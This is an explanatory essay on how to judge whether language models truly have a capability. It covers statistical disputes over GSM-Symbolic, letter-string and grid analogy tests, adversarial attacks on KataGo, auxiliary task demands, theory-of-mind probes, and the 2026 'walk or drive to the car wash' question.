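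A gap that isn't significant may still be real. A comparison with only 100 originals would usually miss a true drop of 4 or 5 points. Most of the models scored lower on the new versions. To test for a common tendency, Ivanova and colleagues chose one model from each of seven families, because related models tend to make the same mistakes. If the new versions were no harder, a tendency this strong would arise 4.7 per cent of the time for the largest models in each family and 7.8 per cent for the smallest. They call this weak evidence that the models did worse.

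Even a real drop might have come from harder arithmetic. One original question involves 62 toys, but its template only allows totals from 100 to 500, so it can't produce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers would lower the model Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all the sums in this question right from 86.6 to 82.1 per cent. Its score on the whole benchmark fell by 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimated effect on the same question was under one point.

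Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked for this and found that 98.3 per cent of the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers to the new versions were correct, against 98.9 per cent for GSM8K. Errors accumulate over several steps. At these rates, every equation would be correct in about 93 and 96 per cent of four-step answers, which could account for 2 points of the model's 8-point drop.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and so obtained the per-question results that Ivanova and colleagues had lacked. Fifty versions of one question are not independent, since a template that is hard for a model lowers its scores on all of them. The researchers therefore resampled whole templates 2,000 times for each model and checked how consistently the difference kept the same direction. The difference was significant for 8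 of the 20 models, whereas chance alone would produce about one.

They also confirmed that the new versions contain larger numbers. When they accounted for this, the drop in scores was no longer statistically significant for four of the eight models. Another check suggests that one of the eight, Phi-2, had trouble with arithmetic. Its scores still dropped when they reworded the worked examples in the prompt, but not when it wrote a short program and let the computer do the sums. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, a model built for mathematics, they found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data. The original hypothesis may therefore be right about some models, but the drop in scores can't support it for all of them.

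In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that their critics were wrong about how reasoning works. They argue that someone who understands a question gets it right every time, whatever names it uses and apart from very rare mistakes, rather than having a 79 per cent chance of doing so. They report that Gemma2-9b was not this consistent even when only the names changed. They also concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

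Their standard is reasonable for the claim that a model always succeeds, and an average can hide violations of it. But a model that makes occasional errors will sometimes get the original question right and a renamed version wrong, just as it would sometimes fail the original on a second attempt. To apply the standard, the tester also has to ask both versions repeatedly, with sampling randomness on, and check whether the model fails the renamed version more often than the original.

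### The five small kiwis

These doubts about significance don't apply to the irrelevant clauses. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Another question included today's prices for some school supplies and the fact that prices had been 10 per cent lower last year. A stronger model, o1-preview, took 10 per cent off the bill.

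Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse with the added clauses. GPT-4o got 95 of the original questions right, which gives an interval of 89 to 98 per cent, and its score of 63.1 with the clauses was below that range. In the comparison of seven families, all seven models did worse, which is the most extreme result possible with seven models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried to help some models by showing them eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, before asking the version that contained it. Llama3-8b did no better than before, although some weaker models improved a good deal. Ivanova and colleagues reject most of the paper's other conclusions but consider these results its most interesting. They suggest also telling the models that some of the information may be irrelevant, which would help to distinguish an inability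 to ignore the clause from an assumption that every number in a school problem should be used.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Unlike GSM-Symbolic, *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) concentrated on one short problem. Models are told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must say how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is her brother's sister too. The researchers tested versions of the problem repeatedly and found what they call a dramatic breakdown in all the leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

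Repeated trials showed that the models had not merely slipped. The researchers also used control problems of a similar form, and the results led them to rule out low-level causes such as trouble reading the sentence or the numbers. A suitable control might ask how many siblings Alice has altogether, which involves the same family and numbers but doesn't require the model to count Alice as somebody's sister. If a model gets the control right every time and the original question wrong, it has a specific difficulty. A marking fault is also less likely, since the same program marks both.

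Most of GSM-Symbolic's 25 models did slightly worse across 100 templates. A decline that broad would matter a great deal, but the difference isn't clearly real. The sibling problem exposes a large, repeatable failure, but only on one kind of question. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that basic reasoning broke down and that standard benchmarks fail to detect this. Their trials and controls support the narrower conclusion that these models couldn't reliably solve this problem. Showing a general failure of reasoning would take many such problems, chosen before anyone knew which ones the models would fail.

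### Models of 2025 and 2026

Both studies tested models that their makers have since replaced. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes GSM-Symbolic as still commonly cited. The sibling problem has been public since June 2024, so a newer model that solves it with the usual wording may have been trained on the answer.

Golsefid (2026) partially updates GSM-Symbolic in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. Golsefid altered the same 100 original questions in several ways and tested four models, including two from 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores on altered questions give more weight to questions whose text changed more.

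| Questions | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrased | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| With spelling errors and similar noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| With irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| With extra background | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |

Golsefid asked each original question three times and used 605 items with irrelevant sentences. With samples of that size, chance could explain o4-mini's loss of 1.4 points. GPT-4o-mini's loss of 21 points is about eight times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two such samples. That calculation treats the items as independent, but they aren't, because each question produced about six of them. Even if the true standard error were twice as large, chance would be a poor explanation for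 the 21-point loss.

The two 2025 models therefore coped with irrelevant sentences that badly affected a model from 2024. This is weaker evidence than a pass on GSM-Symbolic's own clauses would be, because Golsefid's sentences may have been easier to ignore than a remark about five of the kiwis the model has to count. Golsefid used another language model to check that the sentences were irrelevant, and an automatic check that they left the problem's quantities unchanged. Golsefid also found that all four models did worse when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. o4-mini's score fell to 87 per cent, which is also too large a drop to be noise on 600 items, but some of those prompts explicitly told the model to disregard the task.

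## Deciding whether an altered item is a fair test

A defender of o4-mini could reasonably object to some of Golsefid's conflicting instructions. If a model disregards a problem because the prompt tells it to, that isn't evidence that it is bad at arithmetic, so such items may not be among the problems the claim was meant to cover.

Someone defending the claim that a model has a capability can object that any altered item it fails is an unfair test, because every alteration makes the item less like the original. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what is unfair about the item. It may have two good answers, or be a trick that fools people too. It may also be unlike anything the model will be used for, or an opponent may have found it by searching for failures.

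### Items with two good answers

Psychologists study analogy with letter-string puzzles, in which the solver sees one string of letters turn into another and has to change a new string in the same way. For example, if abcd becomes abce, what should ijkl become? Most people answer ijkm, because e follows d and m follows l. But the rule could also be to replace the last letter with e, which gives ijke. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that these puzzles have no single correct answer, although people generally agree on one.

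An altered item is unfair if careful people who haven't seen the answer key give different answers and can defend them, so the tester should ask a few people and note their reasons. The tester should also check whether the model's wrong answers follow a rule. The answer ijke does, but ijkq follows none that Lewis and Mitchell could find.

They sorted a sample of wrong answers to simple puzzles in this way. About 39 per cent of people's wrong answers followed a different but consistent rule, compared with 22 per cent of GPT-4's. If all such answers counted as correct, people's score on these puzzles would rise from 75 to about 85 per cent and GPT-4's from 45 to about 57. These figures are rough because the sample did not reflect how common each kind of error was. Some of the puzzles were clearly ambiguous, but the ambiguity explains very little of the 30-point gap between them.

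### Questions that people also get wrong

Psychologists have written some questions to mislead people. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* describes a test of seven models on 12 such questions, which people often answer incorrectly. Most come from the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The test also included easier versions, which present the same kind of problem more helpfully.

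A mistake that most people also make is no evidence against the claim that a model reasons as well as people do, but it counts fully against the claim that the model calculates medical risks correctly. A wrong diagnosis can harm a patient even if most people would have made the same error.

To decide whether the trick caused the failure, the tester needs scores from people and the model on both the misleading and the plain version. If people and the model do badly on the misleading version and well on the plain one, the trick probably caused the failure. A model that also fails the plain version has some other problem.

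### Inputs the model will never meet

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks. For example, they asked models to add in base nine, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right, so 27 + 35 is 63 rather than 62. They reasoned that a model with a general procedure should do about as well under the new rules as under the original ones. The models beat random guessing on most of the altered tasks, but the researchers concluded that the models relied at least partly on habits that only suited the original rules.

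A shopkeeper could object that no customer's bill is in base nine. The objection is valid if the claim is that the model can add up bills, but not if the claim is that the model understands how written numbers work, because base nine tests that understanding.

If the claim is about a particular use, records of what users ask can settle whether the altered item is a fair test. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen requests resembles the failed item, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that such requests make up less than about one in 1,000 (3 divided by the sample size). That could still mean almost 1,000 failures in a million requests, so it matters how serious each one is. Past requests are also a poor guide to future changes. For example, the invoice company's records for 2026 and 2027 won't contain 29 February, which next occurs in 2028.

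### Failures that an opponent looked for

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone describes bizarre mistakes by image-recognition programs. One program labelled a photograph of an orange as a power drill after a slight change to the image. Such changes hardly ever occur by chance, so somebody has to search for them, usually with another program that tries many changes and keeps the ones that cause mistakes.

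A failure that someone searched for can't show how often the program fails in ordinary use. The objection that it was searched for therefore succeeds against a claim about average performance in a setting where nobody would gain from an attack, such as transcribing old parish registers. It fails for a spam filter, because spammers constantly look for messages that will get through, and the filter's job is to recognise those messages. It also fails against any claim that a program *always* gets something right, since one counterexample disproves that claim no matter how hard someone looked for it.

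For cases in between, the tester needs to know who has a reason to search and how hard the search is. An attack that requires access to a model's internals and a lot of computing is a smaller practical threat than one that a person can memorise and repeat.

### Who decides what a claim covers

The people who claim that a model has a capability, the makers of the benchmark, and the people who use the model might each think they should define the intended distribution. They can all be right, because they are answering different questions.

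In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested GPT-3 on several kinds of analogy, including letter strings. GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of letter-string puzzle. Failures on puzzles with a rearranged alphabet cannot refute that result, because it concerns a particular set of puzzles, and the researchers who made the set were free to use the ordinary alphabet.

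But they also concluded that GPT-3 had "a very general capacity to identify and generalize" patterns of relations. The makers of a benchmark can decide what its score measures, but this claim covers far more than the puzzles in the test. Someone with such a capacity should be able to use it on an unfamiliar alphabet, so the benchmark's use of the ordinary one is no reason to exclude others.

A more general claim covers more inputs, so its defender can exclude fewer failures. If a model fails on an altered alphabet and the defender says the claim was only ever about the ordinary alphabet, the defender has replaced the claim with a narrower one. This is fine as long as the narrower claim also replaces the broad one in the title and the press release.

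A model may deserve its high score, and the claim about it may be true, but a user also has to check whether the claim covers the inputs they will give the model. A failure on an input that occurs every day matters more to that user than whether the score is deserved or the claim is true.

### Comparing a model with people

Scores from people can help to decide whether an altered item is ambiguous, misleading or simply hard, as long as the comparison is fair. Drawing on research on children, Firestone thinks testers should look for obstacles that could hide a capability before concluding from a machine's failure that it lacks that capability. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know about falling, and their poor control of their hands hides it.

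One way to compare people and machines fairly is to give the machines human limits. Elsayed and colleagues passed images through a model of the human eye before image-recognition programs processed them. The alterations that still fooled the programs also fooled people who saw the pictures briefly. Another way is to give people the machine's limits. Some programs must choose from a fixed list of labels, which can lead them to give a pattern of black and white bars the seemingly absurd label "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.

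A fair comparison sometimes requires different items for each subject. Psychologists who study how rats and adults learn from rewards use different rewards for each. Another experiment tested how small a piece of a picture can be before it becomes unrecognisable. When the pieces were chosen to suit people, people's accuracy dropped suddenly at a certain size, while a program's declined gradually. When Funke and colleagues chose pieces to suit the program, its accuracy dropped suddenly too.

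A tester comparing language models with people should normally start by giving both the same items, instructions and solved examples, and the same freedom to think before answering. Lewis and Mitchell showed people one solved example before the letter-string test. They also tried giving the models a prompt that closely followed the people's instructions and included a solved example, but all three models did better with a shorter prompt, so Lewis and Mitchell used that instead. Identical instructions would have understated what the models could do.

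A fair comparison may also confirm that people and networks differ. Firestone discusses another study, in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network did no better than chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the shapes were easy to see. Firestone found no superficial obstacle that could explain the networks' failure and thought it reflected a real difference.

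A model's performance should be compared with that of real people rather than ideal ones. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against scoring machines by an inflated idea of human competence, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". Assuming that people never fail false-belief tasks would be an example of this bias.

### When people also do worse

If an alteration lowers people's scores as well as the model's, the tester should compare the two drops. Lewis and Mitchell did this with 18 puzzles in which the solver reads a story and chooses which of two others is more analogous to it. In many of the puzzles, the correct choice resembled the first story sentence by sentence, which might have given the answer away. When they rewrote the correct choices to remove the resemblance, GPT-4's score fell from 86 to 72 per cent and people's from 78 to 70.

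People and GPT-4 may both have been using the clue, or the rewritten stories may have been harder. GPT-4's score fell about 5 points more than people's did, and only that extra drop could count as evidence of a difference between them. Lewis and Mitchell acknowledge that 18 stories are too few to establish one.

The order of the two choices affected GPT-4 but not people. GPT-4 got all 18 original puzzles right when the correct story came first, but only 13 when it came second. People scored 78 per cent either way. Although GPT-4's average of 86 per cent was higher, the order should not have affected its answers. The original study had found the same bias, with 16 correct answers in one order and 11 in the other. The objections about unfairness don't apply here, because any claim that GPT-4 can recognise the better analogy must cover both orders.

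Hodel and West (2023) argue in *Response* that scoring worse than people, or as well as them, doesn't show whether a model has a capability. Adults would probably do better than children on a test of analogies, they write, but this wouldn't show that children can't reason by analogy. They used people's scores only to check that their altered puzzles were reasonable. This is usually the best use for such scores, except when the claim is that a model matches or beats people.

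### The rearranged alphabet

Hodel and West wrote their puzzles in reply to Webb, Holyoak and Lu. The original puzzles involved six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence, replacing its last letter with the next one in the alphabet, removing a repeated letter or sorting the letters. Hodel and West suspected that GPT-3 did well because its training data contained similar puzzles, so they gave it a made-up alphabet beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r q a and increased the gap between letters from one place to two. For example, if xylk becomes xylb, tnjr should become tnja.

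In the study, 121 students each tried 18 puzzles, which included the original puzzles, puzzles with the larger gap, and puzzles with both the larger gap and the new alphabet. The students did about equally well on all three. GPT-3 tried 50 versions of each type of puzzle. With the larger gap and the new alphabet, it scored below 10 per cent on four of the six types. It did about as well as before on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, where the answer contains only letters already in the string.

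This test changed both the alphabet and the gap. Hodel and West also tried the new alphabet with the original gap, to check that GPT-3 could handle the alphabet at all. On five of the six types, GPT-3 kept at least 30 per cent of its original accuracy. That threshold is low, so the result doesn't show how much of the failure came from the alphabet and how much from the gap.

Lewis and Mitchell changed the alphabet more systematically. They rearranged 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols. They tested 263 people, each on 14 puzzles, and three GPT models. Some puzzles also required the solver to carry the pattern over to a string that differed in further ways, for example by running backwards or containing irrelevant letters. These scores are averages over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one:

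| Further differences | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

GPT-3 seems close to people in the second row, but its figure leaves out the symbol puzzles, on which people did much worse.

On the puzzles with no further differences, people did about equally well with any of the alphabets, while the models got worse as soon as the alphabet changed. On the hardest puzzles, both people and models did badly even with the ordinary alphabet, so rearranging it made little difference to either. A tester who used only the hardest puzzles would have found no weakness specific to the models.

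*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) reports that children and adults easily applied what they knew to unfamiliar kinds of material, but the models didn't. If children can cope with an unfamiliar set of symbols, the altered puzzles probably don't demand special expertise.

### Was it a test of counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that the rearranged alphabet added an auxiliary demand, something an item requires besides the capability it is meant to test. They wrote that a model must work out each letter's position in the new alphabet to solve the puzzles. That requires counting, which language models were known to do badly.

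To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run short programs. They used Hodel and West's alphabet, with gaps of one and two places, and recruited 99 people for the smaller gap and 97 for the larger. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than the people. With code, it got 40 of 60 puzzles right with the smaller gap and 30 of 60 with the larger, and overall it did not differ significantly from the people. With only 60 puzzles for each gap, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

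People also found the larger gap harder. This partly supports Webb's objection, made before Hodel and West tested their students, that the altered puzzles would be harder for people too.

Some of the remaining errors were defensible. In one puzzle, xklyw becomes xylkw, and the solver has to change hrqaj in the same way. Sorting by the new alphabet gives jrqah, but swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example and gives haqrj. Of GPT-4's 50 errors with code, 23 followed an alternative rule like this.

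Lewis and Mitchell reject the argument about counting. A solver doesn't need to know that p is the 21st letter of the made-up alphabet, only which letter comes after it. They had already tested the models on this. Given a rearranged alphabet and one of its letters, GPT-4 named the next letter every time and the previous one at least 97 per cent of the time. GPT-4 could evidently read the new alphabet but often failed to use it in a puzzle. They also note that Webb and colleagues didn't try puzzles with symbols in place of letters.

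Another weakness of the experiment with code is that it changed two things at once. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, although people were free to think before they answered. The version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length first. Either the code or the written reasoning could therefore have produced the improvement, and testing a version that reasoned in writing without code would have helped to separate them.

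Some direct evidence supports the counting explanation. On one type of puzzle with the larger gap, GPT-4 got only one out of ten right, and that was the only one where it used code to measure the gap. But this also means that GPT-4 often failed to identify that the gap needed measuring, and identifying which relation matters is part of solving an analogy.

The two sides also tested different systems. The original claim concerned GPT-3 answering without code, and its broad version does not fit GPT-3's results on the altered puzzles. The reply supports a claim about GPT-4 with code, which could solve many simple analogies in an alphabet it was unlikely to have trained on. To test this, Webb and colleagues tried a second made-up alphabet and got nearly identical results. Lewis and Mitchell did not test models built for extended reasoning, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading models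 of 2026.

### Moving the blank

The argument about counting doesn't obviously apply to another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had invented puzzles in which digits form a pattern in a three-by-three grid, with the bottom-right cell blank. GPT-3 did better on these than the people they tested. Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random cell, and in a separate test they replaced the digits with symbols.

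| | Original grids | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did better than people on the original grids but far worse than people when the blank moved. Moving it can't have made the grids generally ambiguous or misleading, because people did no worse on the altered ones. When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 where the blank was in a simple grid, it answered correctly for all nine positions. GPT-3.5 answered correctly for only six, so it may sometimes have misread the layout.

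The symbols made little difference to either model, which is evidence against a simple memorisation of digits. A better guess is that the models were good at continuing a pattern to its end and poor at working backwards to fill a gap. A defender could call the position of the blank an auxiliary demand, since these models write from beginning to end. But that would support only the claim that they can continue patterns, not the claim that they can work out the rule behind a grid and apply it wherever it is needed. As in the letter-string test, though, the prompt told the models to give only the answer, so we don't know how they would have done with room to reason.

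### KataGo and the ring of stones

The two sides in the letter-string dispute disagreed about what the altered items tested. In the board game Go, the rules settle most such questions. Two players take turns placing stones and can capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo plays Go far better than people do.

Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacking program learned to get KataGo to form a ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured. This worked even when KataGo searched through as many as ten million possible steps of play before each move. The team's Go expert learned the method and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs convincingly.

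KataGo's failure is unambiguous because the rules determine who won. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a study of later versions, describes the positions in such attacks as easy for a human to handle, so this isn't a trick that fools people equally. A claim to play Go covers any legal game, and looking for the other player's weaknesses is part of Go, so the test is fair even if these rings are rare in normal games and an opponent had to search for them.

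The attack doesn't invalidate KataGo's superb results against ordinary opponents. If one opponent in a hundred used it and won 65 per cent of the time, KataGo would lose only about 0.65 per cent of its games this way, and its average would hardly change. It would still beat almost everyone, even though it can't reliably tell when its stones are in danger. Its average might not stay that high for long, because opponents can read about the attack and learn it.

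The attack shows that KataGo has a weakness that people don't share, but it doesn't show that people have no weaknesses of their own. KataGo doesn't learn between games, so an attacker can practise against exactly the same player any number of times. A human champion who lost a large group to this attack would probably recognise it the next time. Nobody can make a champion play millions of games without learning from them, so we don't know what weaknesses a similar search would find in people.

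KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by training it on positions from the attacks. In the 2024 study, researchers then trained their attacker further, and it won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the new attacks. The researchers then produced another attacker, which won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo searched 16 times as much per move as in the previous test.

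These win rates are lower than those Wang and colleagues achieved against the original program, and the later researchers think the extra training made attacks more complicated and may have reduced their range. But the last attack used the same basic method, with a larger and more oblong ring. A player who had learned to check whether a ring of stones was in danger would have checked this one too, so the repairs seem to have taught KataGo more about particular rings than about rings in general.

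## Finding the cause of a failure

KataGo's developers could train the program on positions from the attacks without knowing what it lacked, but a tester who wants to judge a capability needs to know why the model failed. When a model repeatedly fails a fair item, it either lacks something the item requires or has it and doesn't use it. Most items require several things, and the missing one may not be the capability the tester is trying to measure.

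Suppose the invoice company writes a date as 10/02/2028. A model that reads this as 2 October will give the wrong number of days even if it handles leap years correctly. To check, the company can write "10 February 2028" instead. If the model now gets the answer right, the date format was the problem. If it is still a day short, the company can rule out the format and try another explanation.

### Demands that hide a capability

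The company wanted to test calendar arithmetic, so the date format is an auxiliary demand. Psychologists have long argued about such demands in tests of children, who may fail because they can't follow the question. Hu and Frank (2024) applied the argument to language models in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*, testing the same knowledge in more and less demanding ways. For instance, a tester can check whether a model has learned a rule of grammar by asking it whether a sentence is grammatical, but the model then also has to understand the question and express a judgment. It doesn't have to do either if the tester compares the probabilities it assigns to two sentences, as in the BLiMP test.

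The models did better with the less demanding methods, and the gap between methods was widest for small models with little training data. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference between a small model and a large one. The small model may have learned as much grammar but be worse at answering questions about it. Less demanding methods also require care, because a model that has learned no grammar will still pick the right one of two sentences about half the time.

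The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* that treating every failure by a model as a lack of competence is a bias. When a capable person fails a test, we look for an explanation such as tiredness or a confusing question, and they think we should do the same for models. A model may fail because the task makes extra demands, because it has to answer before it has written enough to work out the answer, or because one process inside the network interferes with another.

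This argument doesn't show that any particular failure has such a cause. A defender still has to name the demand and show that the model succeeds without it. A critic can also reply that a capability that depends on help is narrower. If a student can solve equations only after the teacher has written the first line, we wouldn't say without qualification that the student can solve them.

How much narrower it is depends on what kind of help the model needs. The company could tell its model to write out the months before counting, and the same instruction would work for every invoice. But if someone has to point out the leap day each time, that person is doing the part of the work the model can't.

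It also matters whether the missing part belongs to the capability. Knowing that 2028 is a leap year is part of knowing the calendar, but recognising a date format isn't. The boundary is harder to draw for theory of mind.

### One inference at a time

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did badly on the stories about transparent containers, usually following the label. Kosinski had suggested that GPT-3.5 might simply not understand transparency. Pi and colleagues tested this and other explanations with a method they call SCALPEL. They listed the inferences a reader has to make, then added words to the story stating one of them at a time. If a model does much better once the story states an inference, it was probably failing to make that inference itself.

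In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. A reader infers that Anna can see through the container, looks at it while reading the label, and recognises the ice cream. Each percentage below is based on 280 answers, 20 for each of the 14 stories.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
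|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is see-through | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Control: she reads, looks, and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
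| Control: she reads, looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining transparency made no significant difference to either model, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion. Both models improved when the story mentioned that Anna looked at the container, but they were still wrong more often than right. The order of looking and reading made little difference, so the improvement didn't depend on the story mentioning the container last. GPT-4 got most of the answers right only when the story added that Anna recognised the contents.

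The control sentences test two other explanations for that jump. The first is that an extra sentence puts more words between the label and the question, which might make the model less likely to repeat the label. However, a sentence of the same length about recognising the label raised GPT-4's score only to 27 per cent. The second is that mentioning any mental act might prompt the model to think about Anna's mind, but the control sentence with "visualises" raised the score only to 56 per cent. Pi and colleagues added these controls after seeing the main results, so they were not in the registered plan. The second control may also supply some of the missing information, because someone who looks at a transparent container and visualises what is inside probably has the ice cream in mind.

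The results for individual stories make the jump more convincing. In the unmodified version, GPT-4 gave 57 correct answers out of 280, and 20 of them came from one story that it got right every time. On the other 13 stories it was right 14 per cent of the time. Adding the sentence about recognition helped in nearly all of those stories, which would be unlikely if GPT-4 were reacting unpredictably to any change in the text.

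Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching superficial patterns, but that its theory of mind was less robust than a person's. The stories with the added sentence were no more like Kosinski's originals than the ones GPT-4 had failed, so closer resemblance to familiar stories can't explain the improvement.

This changes the verdict on GPT-4 only slightly, because the added sentence, which states that Anna recognised the contents and was delighted, nearly gives the answer away. GPT-4 could make the one inference that remained, so it wasn't bound to follow the label regardless of the story. Its mistake was failing to work out that someone who looks at a transparent container will know what is in it.

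That inference seems better described as part of theory of mind than as an auxiliary demand, because working out what people believe depends heavily on working out what they have seen. Although Pi and colleagues say their results support the argument that altered items can hide a capability, they also call such inferences arguably crucial parts of theory of mind. The failure therefore still counts against a claim that GPT-4 could keep track of what people believe in ordinary stories, but not against the narrower claim that it could work out what someone wants once it had been told what that person knows.

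The experiment left the cause of GPT-3.5's failures largely unknown. Even with all the help, the model was right only 54 per cent of the time, little better than guessing between the two possible answers, ice cream and jam.

### Should I walk or drive?

The 2023 models in that experiment are out of date, but a question that spread in February 2026 raised the same problem with newer ones. A Mastodon user called Kévin wanted to wash his car and asked whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Kévin tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four told him to walk. He should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question about walking to a repair shop has the same form.

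In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through Opper, a company that offers access to many models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first run, 42 chose "walk". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five models were right every time, 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right. In Opper's later poll of 50 models, *I want to wash my car*, 37 chose "walk".

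The repeats show that the failure was systematic for 33 of the models. They also show that one correct answer was misleading. Perplexity's model Sonar answered "drive" on the first run, but its reason was that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than the short drive. In all ten repeats it gave the same reason but concluded that the user should walk. Its one correct answer was therefore no evidence that it had taken into account where the car needed to be.

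Wunderlich also ran the only large test of the common assumption that any person would get the question right. He had the survey company Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive". In his table, 46 of the 53 models did worse than that, although he gives the number as 48 in the text.

We don't know why the other 28.5 per cent chose "walk". Some may have tapped a button without thinking, and others may have imagined that the car was already at the car wash. Unlike the people, the models also had to give a reason, so the conditions differed slightly. The figure refutes the claim that no person would make this mistake. But if the claim is that a model gives sound practical advice, making the mistake every time still counts against that claim.

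### Varying the distance

According to most explanations of the failure, the model responds to the short distance and ignores the purpose of the trip. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the distance, using seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. They asked about a car wash 100 metres away, a petrol station 50 metres away and, for a car with a flat tyre, a tyre shop 80 metres away, each in six phrasings.

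The researchers did not let the models write anything before answering. They calculated a score by subtracting the log probability of "drive" from the log probability of "walk". The score is positive when "walk" is more probable and negative when "drive" is. Six of the seven models got only 9 of their 108 prompts right between them, and Qwen3-8B got 6 of those 9. The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of its 18 right.

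Li and colleagues then asked about the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked about going out for coffee over the same distances. For coffee, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. For the car wash, driving is right at any distance, so if the need to bring the car settled the matter, the score should be negative throughout. These are the results for four of the models:

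| Model | Score at 10 m, coffee | Score at 10 m, car wash | Shortest tested distance at which it prefers driving, coffee | The same, car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B assigned walking about 4,400 times the probability of driving when the trip was for coffee, and about 130 times when it was for the car wash. The change of purpose reduced the model's preference for walking by a factor of more than 30, but walking was still far more probable. In the other five models that failed, the purpose also reduced the preference for walking by too little to reverse it. All six models weighed the purpose against the distance, when the purpose should have decided the answer.

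GPT-OSS-120B answered the car wash question correctly at every distance. Li and colleagues give it little credit for this, because its score for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as its score for coffee. They think it was right mainly because it had only a weak preference for walking to begin with.

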